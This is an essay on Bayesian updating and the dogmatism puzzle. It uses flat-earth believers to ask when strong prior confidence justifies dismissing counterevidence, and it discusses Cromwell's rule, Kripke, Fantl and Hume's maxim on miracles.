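# Should evidence change a confident belief? Bayesian updating, motivated reasoning and the flat-earth objection

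## The question, and the rule for changing degrees of belief

In Bayesian updating, a person assigns a number to how strongly they believe a claim, and a rule of probability theory determines what that number should become when new evidence arrives. The core ideas appear in a 1763 essay by Thomas Bayes, and many philosophers and statisticians now treat the rule as a standard of rational belief. The rule is awkward to apply to people who are already very sure of something and then meet counterevidence, meaning evidence that, taken at face value, counts against what they believe. They can lower their confidence or decide that something is wrong with the evidence. Doubting the evidence is sometimes sensible, as when a pupil at sea level gets a thermometer reading of 70 °C in boiling water and should suspect the thermometer. Philosophers dispute when else this response is reasonable, and whether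 it is reasonable for people who reject all counterevidence this way.

*200 Proofs the Earth Is Not a Spinning Ball* is a YouTube film well known among people who believe that the Earth is flat. Landrum and Olshansky (2020), in *Third-Person Perceptions and Calls for Censorship of Flat Earth Videos on YouTube*, showed 397 American YouTube users one of four thirty-second clips from it, which argued from science, conspiracy, scripture or how things look. Most people find such arguments unpersuasive, at least the first time. But a well-informed viewer might see a much better film, have no ready answer to it, say "it must be faked" and go on believing that the Earth is round. Steve Watson, a retired engineer, defends roughly this attitude in Centre for Inquiry Canada's *On Pseudo-skepticism and the Vice of Open-Mindedness*. He grants a non-zero chance that the Earth is flat, but has great difficulty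 imagining what new evidence could reopen the question, and he regards this as rational and not closed-minded.

In the other case, a committed flat-earther watches a film of the globe shot from a satellite and also says "it must be faked". There are few such people. Landrum and Olshansky cite a 2018 poll in which 5% of Americans doubted that the Earth is round and 2% were certain that it is flat. Flat-earthers typically think that NASA, governments, schools and even airlines are hiding the truth, so a film from NASA is about what they would expect. Space imagery is sometimes fake. *Artemis II* (Ferrero, 2026) discusses false pictures of the Orion capsule that went viral just after its return to Earth.

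Evidence can influence flat-earthers. Asheley Landrum, the psychologist behind the clip experiment, also interviewed 30 people at a 2017 flat-earth conference, and HuffPost reported that 29 of them said they had stopped believing the Earth is round after watching YouTube videos. People keen enough to attend such a conference don't represent the wider public, and they may misremember how they changed their minds. But if their accounts are accurate, nearly all of them once held the ordinary belief and gave it up because of videos.

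### The flat-earth objection

If the first viewer is allowed to say "it must be faked", it is hard to see what stops the second. Spelled out, the worry is this (credence here means how strongly someone believes a claim, as a number between 0 and 1):

1. A well-informed person has a very high credence that the Earth is round.
2. When this person sees an impressive film that seems to prove the Earth flat, it is rational for them to conclude that the film is mistaken or fraudulent.
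3. What makes this rational is the strength of the credence they held beforehand.
4. A committed flat-earther has an equally high credence that the Earth is flat.
5. So it is rational for the flat-earther to conclude that the satellite film is mistaken or fraudulent, and likewise every other proof that the Earth is round.
6. But it is not rational for the flat-earther to dismiss every such proof.
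7. So at least one of steps 2, 3 and 4 is false, or step 5 does not follow from them.

Someone who wants to keep step 2 has to find the fault elsewhere. Step 3 looks like the weak point, since it covers how strong the earlier credence was but not how the person came to hold it. Step 5 also generalizes quickly from one film to every proof, and the most promising replies rely on the difference between explaining away one report and explaining away thousands. Judging these objections requires the rule for changing degrees of belief.

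### Bayes' rule in odds form

The philosopher Katherine Dormandy (2012), writing in *Rationality*, gives a reason for working with credences instead of plain beliefs. Two people may both believe that it will rain, but only the more confident one bothers to carry an umbrella. Similarly, evidence such as a film can weaken a belief considerably without destroying it, and we can't describe that change using only "believes" and "does not believe".

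Someone's credence before taking a piece of evidence into account is their prior, and their credence afterwards is their posterior. Odds express credences as a ratio. In LessWrong's *Bayes' rule*, for example, someone who thinks Professor Plum is twice as likely as Miss Scarlet to be guilty of murder has odds of 2 to 1 on Plum. Dividing one side of the odds by the sum of both sides gives that side's probability. In an example from Alignment Forum's *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, odds of 3 to 4 become 3/7, or about 43%.

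The likelihood ratio measures the evidence. It is the number of times more probable the evidence is if one claim is true than if its rival is. For a claim H, its denial ¬H and evidence E, the rule is

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\neg H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)}$$

or in words, posterior odds equal prior odds times likelihood ratio.

A person with 99% credence in a claim holds it at odds of 99 to 1. If they meet evidence that is 20 times more likely if the claim is false than if it is true, the odds become 99 to 20, and their credence falls to 99/119, or about 83%. Their doubt has grown from one chance in a hundred to about one in six, though this is compatible with still believing the claim. A second piece of evidence, equally strong and independent of the first, would bring the odds to 99 to 400 and the credence to about 20%.

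With a stronger prior, the same evidence changes the credence much less. At a million to one, a single twenty-fold piece of counterevidence leaves odds of 50,000 to 1, a change hardly anyone would notice in themselves. It takes five such pieces to bring the belief below even odds, provided they do not share a source of error. So the rule partly vindicates the well-informed viewer, since one good film should leave a very strong belief nearly where it was. But the film should leave the credence exactly unchanged only if it was just as likely to turn up whether or not the belief is true. People who say "it must be faked" often confuse a very small change in credence with no change at all.

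John D. Cook's *Musicians, drunks, and Oliver Cromwell* (2008) uses two examples to show how much the prior affects the conclusion. A musician claims to be able to identify composers and is right ten times out of ten. A drunk claims to be able to predict coin tosses and is also right ten times out of ten. If every trial offers two answers, a guesser would get all ten right once in 1,024 attempts, so the likelihood ratio in favour of a perfect gift is 1,024 in both cases, and the odds of each claim rise by that factor. If we start at even odds for the musician, our credence rises to 99.9%. If we start at one in a million for the drunk, it rises to about 0.1%.

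A flat-earther can make the same calculation. If their prior is 99 to 1 for a flat Earth and the satellite film is 20 times likelier if the Earth is round, they too end at 83%, still believing. Bayes' rule determines how evidence changes a degree of belief, but not what the starting degree should be. Hanti Lin's "Bayesian Epistemology", in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, calls this the problem of the priors. Subjective Bayesians permit any credences that satisfy the rules of probability, and their critics object that this allows almost any starting belief. Objective Bayesians want further constraints, such as spreading credence evenly where there is no reason to favour one possibility, but the result depends on how the possibilities are divided. If all we know of a square is that its side is between 1 and 4 cm, an even spread over lengths gives different probabilities from an even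 spread over areas.

Subjective Bayesians reply that shared evidence should eventually swamp different starting points. Theorems show that, under certain conditions, two people must be certain that their credences will merge as the shared evidence accumulates without limit. Lin's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists the worries that the merging may not in fact happen and that it may take too long. The theorems offer the round-earther some comfort, but they don't show that the flat-earther is irrational today.

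### Cromwell's rule

The theorems do not apply to someone who starts with a credence of exactly 1 or 0, because no amount of evidence can change it. A credence of 1 means odds of 1 to 0, and multiplying the zero by 20, or by 20 billion, still gives zero. Similarly, someone who thinks it strictly impossible for drunks to foresee coin tosses has a credence of 0 and will keep it through a million correct calls.

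The statistician Dennis Lindley concluded that only claims logic can settle should get a credence of 0 or 1, a principle that Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law* states in nearly those terms. Lindley named it after Oliver Cromwell, who wrote to the Church of Scotland in 1650 begging its leaders to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Statistics How To's *Cromwell's Rule* quotes Lindley's warning that a person who gives a claim zero probability "will never be influenced by any data, which is surely absurd". Lindley advised leaving a little probability even for the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. A probability of one in a million would be enough for astronauts returning with samples of the cheese to change one's mind.

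Certainty is much further from high confidence than the small gap between 99.9999% and 100% suggests. Taking logarithms of the odds turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, so each piece of evidence changes a person's log odds by a finite amount. A credence of 1 corresponds to infinite log odds. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* concludes that no finite amount of ordinary evidence can make someone with finite prior log odds certain. By the same arithmetic, such evidence cannot lower the credence of someone who starts out certain.

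Philosophers have found problems with applying the rule universally. Ordinary updating raises the credence in the evidence to 1, which breaks the rule. Defenders answer with Richard Jeffrey's more flexible version of updating, in which an experience raises the credence in some claim without making it certain. Another problem concerns a coin of unknown bias. Someone who spreads their credence evenly over every possible bias between 0 and 1 must give zero credence to the coin being exactly fair, yet they don't seem to be making a mistake.

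These difficulties are real, but they hardly affect the question of the Earth's shape, where the distinction is useful. Watson grants some chance of being wrong, so enough evidence could in principle shift that position. The 2% in the poll who called themselves certain may mean a probability of exactly 1 or only "very sure", and we can't tell which from a survey answer. If they mean exactly 1, no argument can persuade them, and the fault lies in their starting probability.

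### Nobody can expect to win every test

Bayes' rule also constrains what a person may expect before the evidence comes in. A test has several possible results, and each would lead to some posterior. Weight each of those posteriors by how likely its result is, add them up, and the total must equal the prior. Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025), in *The Principle of Redundant Reflection*, prove this in a couple of lines from the law of total probability. For a test with two results,

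$$P(H) = P(H \mid E)\,P(E) + P(H \mid \neg E)\,P(\neg E)$$

If both posteriors were above the prior, their weighted average would be too, and the equation would fail.

In their worked case, an analyst starts with equal credence in two hypotheses: that the chance of success is exactly one half, and that it could be anything. After five successes in a row, the analyst's credence in the second hypothesis is 0.84. A sixth success has a probability of about 0.80 and would raise that credence to 0.90. A failure has a probability of about 0.20 and would lower it to 0.60. Weighted by their probabilities, the possible gain and loss cancel exactly.

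That lopsided pattern is normal for anyone with a confident belief. Suppose the awkward evidence turns up 4% of the time if the belief is true and 80% of the time if it is false. The person at 99% then has about a 95% chance of not seeing it, in which case their credence rises to 99.8%. They have about a 5% chance of seeing it, in which case their credence falls to the 83% worked out above. They should expect the test to support their belief, but be prepared to lower their credence a lot if it doesn't.

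LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, named for this principle, adds the corollary that if seeing something would count in favour of a belief, failing to see it must count against that belief, at least slightly. Treating both an observation and its absence as support for a belief is therefore illegitimate, whatever one's prior. Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of many accused witches in the seventeenth century, recorded judges reasoning this way. If a woman fled on hearing the accusation, they took it as proof of her guilt, and if she stayed, they said the devil had held her there. A flat-earther may consistently hold that a satellite film is some evidence of a cover-up. But then the absence of such films must be some evidence against a cover-up, and anyone who would have treated their absence as a sign of suppression has broken the rule.

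The principle assumes that the person expects to keep reasoning well. Lin's entry describes someone eating spaghetti who knows that in a year they will have forgotten the meal. They expect their credence that they ate spaghetti to be low by then, but this gives them no reason to lower it now. Something similar may apply to a person who expects a slick film to sway them with its music and editing.

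In July 2019, the economist Bryan Caplan drew a less obvious consequence on Econlib, an economics site. He argued that readers should ask whether an argument for a claim is stronger or weaker than they expected, and should believe the claim less if it is weaker. Most of us suppose that such an argument will either strengthen our belief or leave it unchanged. But if a brilliant friend offers a mediocre defence of a claim, that is some evidence that no better defence exists.

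This is right but incomplete, and it is easy to misapply, as Peter Gerdes, one of Caplan's readers, pointed out. The appearance of an argument is also evidence. Suppose a reader starts at even odds, and a study supporting the claim is twice as likely to appear if the claim is true. Its appearance alone raises the reader's credence to 67%. If the study then proves feeble, and such a study is two-thirds as likely to be feeble if the claim is true as if it is false, the credence falls to 57%, which is still higher than before the reader heard of the study. Gerdes also objected that people rarely make the best case for what they believe, especially on social media, where much of the talk serves to show which side they are on. A weak argument from such a source is therefore only slight evidence that there are no strong ones.

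### Three separate questions

Arguments about stubborn people tend to mix up two questions. The first is whether it is ever rational to resist strong counterevidence. This is a question for philosophy and probability theory, and no survey of how people behave could settle it. The second is whether people do resist, and by how much, which has to be answered with experiments and historical records. Stubborn people may change their beliefs more than their reputation suggests.

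The hardest question to answer is whether people who resist evidence do so rationally. A viewer who rates a flat-earth clip zero out of a hundred may have weighed it against a lifetime of other evidence or may simply dislike its conclusion, and the rating would be the same. Landrum, Olshansky and Richards, in *Differential susceptibility to misleading flat earth arguments on youtube*, found that people less inclined to believe conspiracy theories were unmoved by the clips, regardless of how much science they understood. Viewers who knew little science and still rejected the clips were right about the Earth, but their ratings cannot show whether they had a good reason, such as a sound sense of whom to trust.

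## Philosophical arguments: may someone who knows ignore contrary evidence?

Bayes' rule lets a very confident person change their mind very little when they meet counterevidence. But according to a famous argument in the theory of knowledge, if you know something, you may ignore all the evidence against it, however strong. Philosophers call this argument the dogmatism puzzle because each step looks right, yet hardly anyone accepts the conclusion.

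The American philosopher Saul Kripke presented the argument in a 1972 lecture to the Moral Sciences Club in Cambridge, but did not publish a revised version until 2011. Most philosophers learned of it from Gilbert Harman's book *Thought* (1973), which credits Kripke.

### The argument, step by step

Suppose that you have just left your car in the school parking lot and remember doing so. Later your reliable friend Doug tells you that the car isn't there. The example comes from the philosopher Roy Sorensen, and Sharon and Spectre, in *Dogmatism Repuzzled*, use it to discuss an argument that runs roughly like this:

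1. You know that your car is in the lot.
2. You know that if it is in the lot, any evidence that it is elsewhere is misleading. (In this argument, "misleading" only means that the evidence supports something false.)
3. If you know some things and correctly deduce another from them, you know that too. Philosophers call this principle closure.
4. So you know that any evidence that your car is elsewhere is misleading.
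5. Doug's report is evidence that your car is elsewhere.
6. So you know that Doug's report is misleading.
7. You may ignore evidence that you know to be misleading. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, who wrote an influential paper on the puzzle in 2014, named this principle Entitlement.
8. So you may ignore Doug's report.

The same reasoning would let you ignore a phone call from the towing company, and then the sight of an empty parking space.

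Philosophers have drawn different conclusions from this. According to Borges (2015), Kripke meant it as an attack on the view that knowing something requires ruling out every possibility incompatible with it. Baumann, in *Knowledge and Dogmatism*, traces a sceptical version to Peter Unger. On this version, if knowledge would make it acceptable to ignore contrary evidence, and ignoring contrary evidence is never acceptable, then nobody knows anything.

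The question is hard partly because "ignore" can mean several things. You might not look for evidence against your belief. Most of us never check that our car is where we left it, and few people would call that dogmatic. You might decline to engage with evidence that someone offers you, for example by leaving a book unread. Or you might take in the evidence and leave your credence exactly where it was. The puzzle most directly concerns this last sense, which is also the hardest to defend.

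### Harman and Sorensen: the knowledge doesn't survive

Harman replies that the argument overlooks how getting new evidence can make you lose knowledge. Before Doug speaks, you know where your car is, so you know that any contrary evidence is misleading. But his report may be strong enough that you no longer know where the car is. If so, you no longer know that his report is misleading either, and step 6 is false.

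We can put numbers on this, as Beddor does in *The Toxin and the Dogmatist*. Suppose that knowledge requires a credence of at least 95%, and that you start at 99%. If Doug's report is 20 times more likely when the car is gone than when it is in the lot, your credence falls to 83%, as in the earlier example. You still think the car is probably in the lot, but you no longer know it.

Most philosophers who write about the puzzle accept something like Harman's account. Sharon and Spectre agree with it as far as it goes, but object that it only says knowledge isn't vulnerable until it is. On Harman's account, you still know before Doug speaks that he will be wrong if he says the car has gone, which is a lot to know just from remembering where you parked.

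Sorensen replies that you do know the conditional "if Doug reports that my car isn't there, his report is misleading", but that it is junk knowledge, because you can't use it. Someone who says "if Mary comes to the party, I will dance in the street with my underwear on my head" is expressing confidence that Mary won't come. If she does come, they will drop the conditional instead of dancing. Similarly, if Doug does report that the car is missing, you should drop the conditional about him instead of concluding that he is mistaken.

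This works well for Doug, because he can't report something to you without your finding out about it. Sharon and Spectre object that counterevidence can also exist without your knowing. In an example from John Hawthorne, a football fan reads in *The Times* that Manchester United won, which is true. He deduces that either *The Times* and *The Guardian* both got the result right or *The Guardian* got it wrong. Unknown to him, *The Guardian* did get it wrong. He never sees its report, so nothing prompts him to give up what he deduced, but most people are reluctant to say that he knew it. Hawthorne thinks they are confusing useless knowledge with no knowledge at all. I doubt that intuitions about such an odd case can settle the matter, but the fan's position is at least harmless, because he would give up what he deduced if he ever needed to rely on it.

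### Weak evidence, and whether you may ignore it

Lasonen-Aarnio found a harder version of the puzzle. Suppose that, instead of Doug, a stranger mentions seeing a car a bit like yours leaving the lot, and that this remark is only twice as likely if your car is gone as if it is still there. By Bayes' rule, your credence should fall from 99% to about 98%, which is still high enough for knowledge. So you still know that your car is in the lot, and hence that the stranger's remark is misleading. By Entitlement, you may then ignore the remark and stay at 99%, which conflicts with Bayes' rule.

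Harman's reply doesn't help here, since the person still has the knowledge. Lasonen-Aarnio concludes that we must either give up Entitlement, which she regards as a serious drawback, or accept some dogmatism.

Ye (2015), in *Misleading Evidence and the Dogmatism Puzzle*, rejects the principle that you may ignore evidence you know to be misleading, and I think the reasons are convincing. Suppose you know that your friend Philip, a swimming champion, won't drown today, and you then learn that he has gone swimming. This evidence is misleading because it supports the false claim that he will drown. It still makes his drowning slightly more likely, since he can't drown in the pool unless he goes there. Likewise, three heads in a row from a coin you know to be fair should make you slightly more suspicious of it.

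You can know that evidence points to a false conclusion without knowing that it is unreliable. Entitlement, the principle that you may ignore evidence you know to be misleading, seems obvious because "misleading" usually suggests that something is wrong with the evidence. Knowing that a friend is drunk, for example, gives you reason to doubt what he says.

One objection is that if you know the car is in the lot, you also know that lowering your credence will make it less accurate, so you seem to have no reason to lower it. Ye answers with a bet in which you win two dollars if you have hands and die if you don't. You know that you have hands, so you know that taking the bet would leave you better off, but you should still refuse it. Knowledge falls short of certainty, and when the remaining chance of error matters, you should go by the probabilities.

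Another of Ye's examples resembles the case of someone who says that a film "must be faked". A very reliable newspaper reports that team A won, and your credence in this is 90%. A less reliable paper reports that team B won, and you drop to 80%, which in this example is still enough for knowledge. You then wonder how the second paper could have made such a mistake, and conclude that one of its few sloppy reporters must have written the story. Ye says you can't now go back to 90%, as though you had never seen the second report, because you aren't certain that a sloppy reporter wrote it.

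The 80% already took into account how often that newspaper gets things wrong. Your only reason to suspect this particular reporter is your belief that team A won, so I think using the suspicion to restore the belief counts the belief as evidence for itself. A flat-earther makes this mistake if he infers from the Earth's flatness that NASA faked a film, then gives the film no weight because it is fake. A round-earther makes the same mistake if he reasons this way about a flat-earth film.

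### Does knowing something tell you that contrary evidence is misleading?

Some philosophers object earlier in the argument, at step 4. Sharon and Spectre think the puzzle is a serious problem for closure. They argue that your memory of parking the car is good evidence that the car is in the lot, but no evidence that Doug would be wrong if he said otherwise. Ye is unconvinced. Closure tends to look doubtful when people combine many slightly risky premises, but this argument doesn't do that, since evidence against a truth is misleading by definition.

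Simpson (2024), in *The Dogmatism Puzzle Undone*, keeps a weaker form of closure. Elena knows that there is an exam tomorrow because her teacher said so. She realises that if her trustworthy friend Bobbie told her it was cancelled, or the school announced that it had fired the teacher, it wouldn't be rational for her to dismiss this evidence as misleading. Simpson argues that this realisation undermines her grounds for thinking that all contrary evidence is misleading, but not her grounds for expecting the exam. So she still knows that there is an exam, but she doesn't know that all evidence against it is misleading.

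To make this work, Simpson has to restrict closure to cases in which nothing undermines the conclusion. He argues that we need this restriction anyway. Suppose Grace correctly deduces a conclusion from a premise she knows, but just as she finishes, an expert logician wrongly tells her that the deduction is invalid. She plausibly doesn't know the conclusion, even though she still knows the premise.

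The problem is that it sounds strange to say "I know that there is an exam tomorrow, but for all I know there is non-misleading evidence that there isn't". Simpson replies that anyone who thinks we can know things without being infallible should expect to say things like this. I think he's right that Elena shouldn't believe the sweeping claim in a way that would guide her, but Sorensen's idea of junk knowledge gives the same result without changing closure.

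Simpson also keeps Entitlement. His example is someone who has studied climate science closely and then hears some oil executives deny that humans are warming the planet. Simpson thinks this person may ignore the testimony because they know it is misleading. They can probably ignore it, but I doubt that their knowledge is the reason. Oil executives would be likely to deny it whether or not it were true, so their denial is hardly evidence. If an independent climate scientist with a good record denied it, the same person should become a little less confident.

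### Deciding in advance

In his published version, Kripke pointed out that Harman explains what you should do once Doug has spoken, but not whether you may decide beforehand, while you still know where your car is, to ignore him. You could also avoid Doug altogether, or take a pill that would stop you from ever changing your mind.

Beddor compares resolving to disregard evidence to Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. An eccentric billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day. You don't have to drink it to get the money. By the afternoon you will either have the money or not, so drinking will be pointless, and you know this now. Many philosophers conclude that you can't rationally intend to drink it. Beddor holds that it's irrational to intend to do something you know will be irrational when the time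 comes. Since it will be irrational to disregard Doug's report once he has made it, it's irrational to intend now to disregard it.

Avoiding Doug is different, as Beddor recognises, because if you never hear his report, you never fail to respond to it. Salow (2024), in *Fallibility and Dogmatism*, has a solution that covers this too. Suppose that you pick up a suitcase and judge that it weighs about 15 kg, and certainly between 12 and 18. Someone offers to tell you whether it weighs more than 17.5 kg. A dogmatist might reason as follows:

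- If it doesn't, I will go on believing that it weighs less than 18 kg, so I will have gained nothing.
- If it does, I will stop believing that it weighs less than 18 kg. But that belief is true, so I will be worse off.
- So finding out can't help and might hurt, and I should refuse.

The mistake is in the second step. The information makes a difference only if the suitcase weighs more than 17.5 kg. If it does, your original estimate was badly off, and you shouldn't be sure that the true weight is under 18 kg. So you shouldn't assume that the belief you would lose is true. Salow argues more generally that we should stay open to evidence because, if we found strong evidence against our view, there would be a good chance that we were wrong. You can accept this without assigning a probability to being wrong now.

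Salow also notes that the problem may not arise in many of the standard examples. If you trust *The Times* about last night's match, you probably expect *The Guardian* to agree, so you have no reason to avoid reading it. Similarly, someone who really thinks they know the Earth's shape should expect a careful measurement to support them, and going out of their way to avoid it suggests they are less sure than they say.

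Ye says that knowledge allows us to end an inquiry in the sense that we can stop looking for more evidence, though we still have to take account of any we acquire. This seems right, and it explains why someone who knows the earth is round needn't seek out flat-earth films.

### Fantl: arguments in which you can't find a flaw

So far, the contrary evidence has been something like a report, but it can also be an argument. Every step of an argument against something you believe may seem right to you, and you may be unable to say what is wrong with it. In *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, Fantl defends the unfashionable view that even then you can sometimes know that the conclusion is false and be right to stay fully confident of this.

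Everyone accepts that you can sometimes know something despite contrary evidence you can't explain. You know that 1 does not equal 0 even if you can't find the error in a trick proof, and that a magician's rabbit didn't appear by magic even if you can't explain how it got into the hat. If you committed a murder and the police find someone else's fingerprints on the weapon, you still know that you did it, even if you can't explain the fingerprints. Fantl thinks the same is true of many controversial subjects, such as whether vaccines cause autism.

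His reason is that clever people are always trying to come up with good arguments for false positions. For almost any controversial claim a layperson knows, it would be unsurprising if there were an argument against it that they couldn't fault. If they can know the claim while realising that such an argument could easily exist, then finding one often shouldn't make much difference.

Fantl uses Bayes' rule to make this precise. The relevant likelihood ratio is the probability that a misleading argument would seem flawless to you, divided by the probability that a sound one would.

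Suppose an amateur and an expert are each 99% sure that a statistical argument is misleading before they read it. Both would find a sound argument of this sort flawless 90% of the time, but a misleading one would seem flawless to the amateur 80% of the time and to the expert only 2% of the time. If the argument seems flawless to the amateur, the odds that it's misleading fall from 99:1 to 88:1, and the amateur should still be 98.9% sure. If it seems flawless to the expert, the odds fall to 2.2:1, and the expert should be only about 69% sure. The numbers are made up, but they show how an amateur can be less likely than an expert to be misled by a clever mistake.

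Fantl admits that the same arithmetic can also work against the believer. If you are so biased that you would find a flaw in almost any argument against your view, you learn very little from finding one.

But an argument usually provides evidence beyond the fact that it seems flawless. Fantl replies with an example from David Christensen. You solve a logic puzzle, then learn that you have taken a drug that makes 80% of people get such puzzles wrong. Even if you are one of the other 20% and your reasoning was perfect, you should become much less confident of your answer. Fantl thinks amateurs are in a similar position with arguments they aren't competent to judge, and that they should set the details aside and consider only that the argument looked good to someone like them.

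Fantl argues that people who set aside contrary evidence needn't also set aside their reasons for their own view, because they may be better at judging those reasons. I think this is the weakest part of his case, because a flat-earther could say the same thing. He can see that the ground looks flat, and he can't follow the mathematics of satellite orbits. Fantl rejects any general rule that seeing beats theory, since we rightly trust theory over our eyes at magic shows. Fantl can also say that the flat-earther doesn't *know* that the Earth is flat, because it isn't. But that doesn't help someone who is trying to find out whether their own confidence is justified.

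### Scott Alexander's learned helplessness

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander makes a related case in the essay "Epistemic Learned Helplessness". Alexander describes being convinced by Immanuel Velikovsky's theories about ancient history, which scholars reject, then by the rebuttals, and then by the replies to the rebuttals. Alexander concluded that in fields where false arguments seem as good as true ones, feeling convinced is worthless as evidence, and it's safer to stick with the mainstream view.

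In Fantl's terms, Alexander is saying the likelihood ratio is about 1. This point would have been useful to the YouTube converts Landrum interviewed at the flat-earth conference.

A flat-earther who was persuaded by videos can't consistently use the same defence. If he dismisses physicists' arguments that he can't refute, on the grounds that clever arguments are easy to make, he should also dismiss the videos and go back to what he believed before he saw them. Ordinary belief in a round Earth rests much less on any one persuasive argument than on trust in a great many people who would have noticed if it were false. The defence doesn't work as well for someone who was brought up to believe in a flat Earth, and it would also have kept people in the past from accepting many new ideas that were true. I think Alexander's policy is a good one for amateurs but would be disastrous if everyone in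 a field adopted it.

### Ballantyne's objections

Nathan Ballantyne agrees with Fantl that you can sometimes dismiss an argument without finding the flaw, but in *Let Me Think About It More* (2024) he disagrees about why. Suppose you read an article by industry-funded scientists arguing that nobody has shown that smoking causes cancer, and you can't see what is wrong with it. Ballantyne thinks you can dismiss it because you know about the expert consensus and who paid for the article, not because you are an amateur.

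Fantl also thinks that an amateur can know some things because they just seem obvious. Ballantyne objects that a sense of what is obvious is reliable only if it has been trained on enough of the relevant facts. An amateur's sense of an obscure subject hasn't been, so an amateur who is right about such a subject would be right by luck.

His other worry is that amateurs know they would have to change their minds at least a little if they had done the work to become experts and still found the argument flawless. It seems odd that not having done the work should excuse them from this.

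Fantl replied, also in 2024, that the amateur can say, "This looks worrying to me, but then it would, since I don't really understand it. An expert could presumably see where it goes wrong." If the amateur learns that experts can't see where it goes wrong, this new evidence may destroy their knowledge. As for obviousness, you don't have to be a moral philosopher to know that some acts are horribly wrong, and amateurs often have other good reasons for their beliefs.

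I think that Fantl is right about reflective amateurs, but that his reply brings him closer to Ballantyne than he acknowledges. The amateur's attitude is reasonable because of what the amateur expects experts would find, and that expectation can be checked. The flat-earther has to expect that competent physicists would find the flaw in the case for a round Earth, but physicists have had a very long time to look and haven't found one.

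### Talking to people without being open to persuasion

Fantl thinks that if you know an argument is misleading, in ordinary situations you shouldn't engage with it open-mindedly, meaning that you shouldn't be willing to lose confidence if you find no flaw in it. He accepts Entitlement, and with it a limited version of the dogmatist's conclusion. But he thinks engaging with a closed mind is often a bad idea too, because you have to either hide your attitude, which is insincere, or reveal it, which gives the other person little reason to listen. So he thinks you often shouldn't engage at all.

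The philosopher Heather Battaly defines closed-mindedness as being unwilling or unable to engage seriously with relevant intellectual options. She considers academics who debate flat-earthers but are not willing to change their minds. They may be closed-minded in this sense even if they answer every point, since a person can engage with an argument at length without being prepared to update on it. Battaly argues that closed-mindedness is usually a vice but can be a virtue in a hostile environment, where falsehoods are everywhere and taking them seriously would do more harm than good.

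Miriam Schleifer McCormick thinks Fantl exaggerates how hard it is to do this honestly. She suggests treating a friend's troubling beliefs somewhat as we would treat troubling emotions, by thinking about what caused them. She adds that we can avoid deceiving people without announcing all our motives. Fantl agrees that it's possible but says it takes a kind of charisma he lacks. If your friend has fallen for the QAnon conspiracy theory and sends you a list of websites, he wants you to go through them point by point, not to tell him that he believes all this because he has been stuck at home and out of work.

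This dispute is mostly about persuasion and manners, and I don't think it has much bearing on what either person should believe. Even if Fantl is right that you should decline the debate, it doesn't follow that nothing you hear in it should change your credence.

### The problem of thinking that you know

All the permissions Fantl offers apply only if you actually know the claim in question. Since nobody can know something false, the permissions never apply to a flat-earther's belief in a flat Earth. This gives a quick answer to the flat-earth objection. The two viewers who say "it must be faked" may be equally confident, but only one knows what shape the Earth is.

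The answer is correct but not very useful, because the flat-earther also thinks he knows. Ballantyne points out that when a subject is controversial, whether you know is often in dispute. Fantl concedes that his advice is complete only for people who can work out whether they know, and says that his book offers little help with this. Michael Veber objected to Entitlement on similar grounds in 2004, arguing that people are often wrong about what they know, so anyone who adopts the principle will end up disregarding good evidence that they merely think is misleading.

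In a more recent paper in the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy*, Veber treats the puzzle as a question about how to conduct an inquiry and recommends "following the argument wherever it leads". This policy would stop people from using their supposed knowledge to dismiss contrary evidence. But whether it leads them to the truth depends on how well they judge arguments, and the people at Landrum's conference could also say that they had followed the argument.

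## How to weigh evidence that may itself be wrong

Someone who can't tell whether they know something can still ask how likely a report against it is to be mistaken. The Scottish philosopher David Hume suggested how to do this for reports of miracles in *Of Miracles* (1748). He imagines a man telling him that he saw a dead person come back to life, and asks whether it is more likely that the dead person rose or that the man is lying or mistaken. Hume would believe the story only if "its falsehood would be more miraculous" than the event.

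This looks like plain good sense. But if we applied it to newspapers, we could never find out who had won the lottery.

### The lottery report

Richard Price, the minister who got Bayes's essay published after Bayes died, raised this objection in a 1767 book. *The True Title of Bayes's Essay* (2013) describes the book as a direct probabilistic challenge to Hume. The odds against any particular lottery result are enormous before it is announced, yet we believe even the most ordinary report of it.

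Suppose a lottery sells 10 million tickets, and a newspaper prints the wrong winning number 1% of the time, with every wrong number equally likely. Today it reports that ticket 4,217,306 won. The prior probability of that win was 1 in 10 million, and the chance of a mistake was 1 in 100. On Hume's comparison, a mistake is 100,000 times more likely than the win, so we should refuse to believe the newspaper, whatever number it prints.

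The 1 in 100 figure is the chance of any mistake at all, and very few mistakes would produce this report. In a billion such draws, ticket 4,217,306 wins about 100 times, and the newspaper correctly names it in about 99 of them. The newspaper also makes about 10 million mistakes, but these are spread over 10 million numbers, so only about one of them names this ticket. When the newspaper reports that 4,217,306 has won, it is therefore right about 99 times in 100.

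Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, gets the same odds from a smaller lottery and revises Hume's maxim accordingly. Under the revised maxim, we should weigh an event's improbability against the probability that a false report of that particular event would appear, not against the witness's general unreliability.

The prior still matters. Suppose you hold ticket 4,217,306 and ring the newspaper to ask whether it won. The clerk, who gives the wrong answer 1% of the time, says yes. Over a billion calls like this, the clerk would say yes correctly 99 times and wrongly about 10 million times, so your chance of having won is about 1 in 100,000. The clerk is as reliable as the newspaper was, but a yes-or-no question leaves only one way to be wrong, so every mistake about a losing ticket is a yes.

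Suppose an honest witness who is wrong one time in ten reports that someone drew the only black ball from a heap with 99 white ones. In a thousand such draws, the witness would, on average, correctly report a black ball 9 times and mistake a white one for it 99 times, so the report deserves a credence of about 1 in 12. Price wrongly thought that the odds were nine to one in favor of anything such a witness reported, including this.

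Price did see that motives matter. If people have bet on a lottery number and a man who knows about the bet tells them it has won, they will doubt him, though they would believe a stranger who knew nothing of the bet. A liar or joker who knows about the bet would name that number rather than one chosen at random.

Miracle stories are more like the phone call and the bet than like the newspaper. Hume devoted the second half of his essay to people's love of marvels and the temptation to invent them for a holy cause. Millican thinks this psychological part matters more than Hume's maxim, because we need to know how often people falsely report that kind of event.

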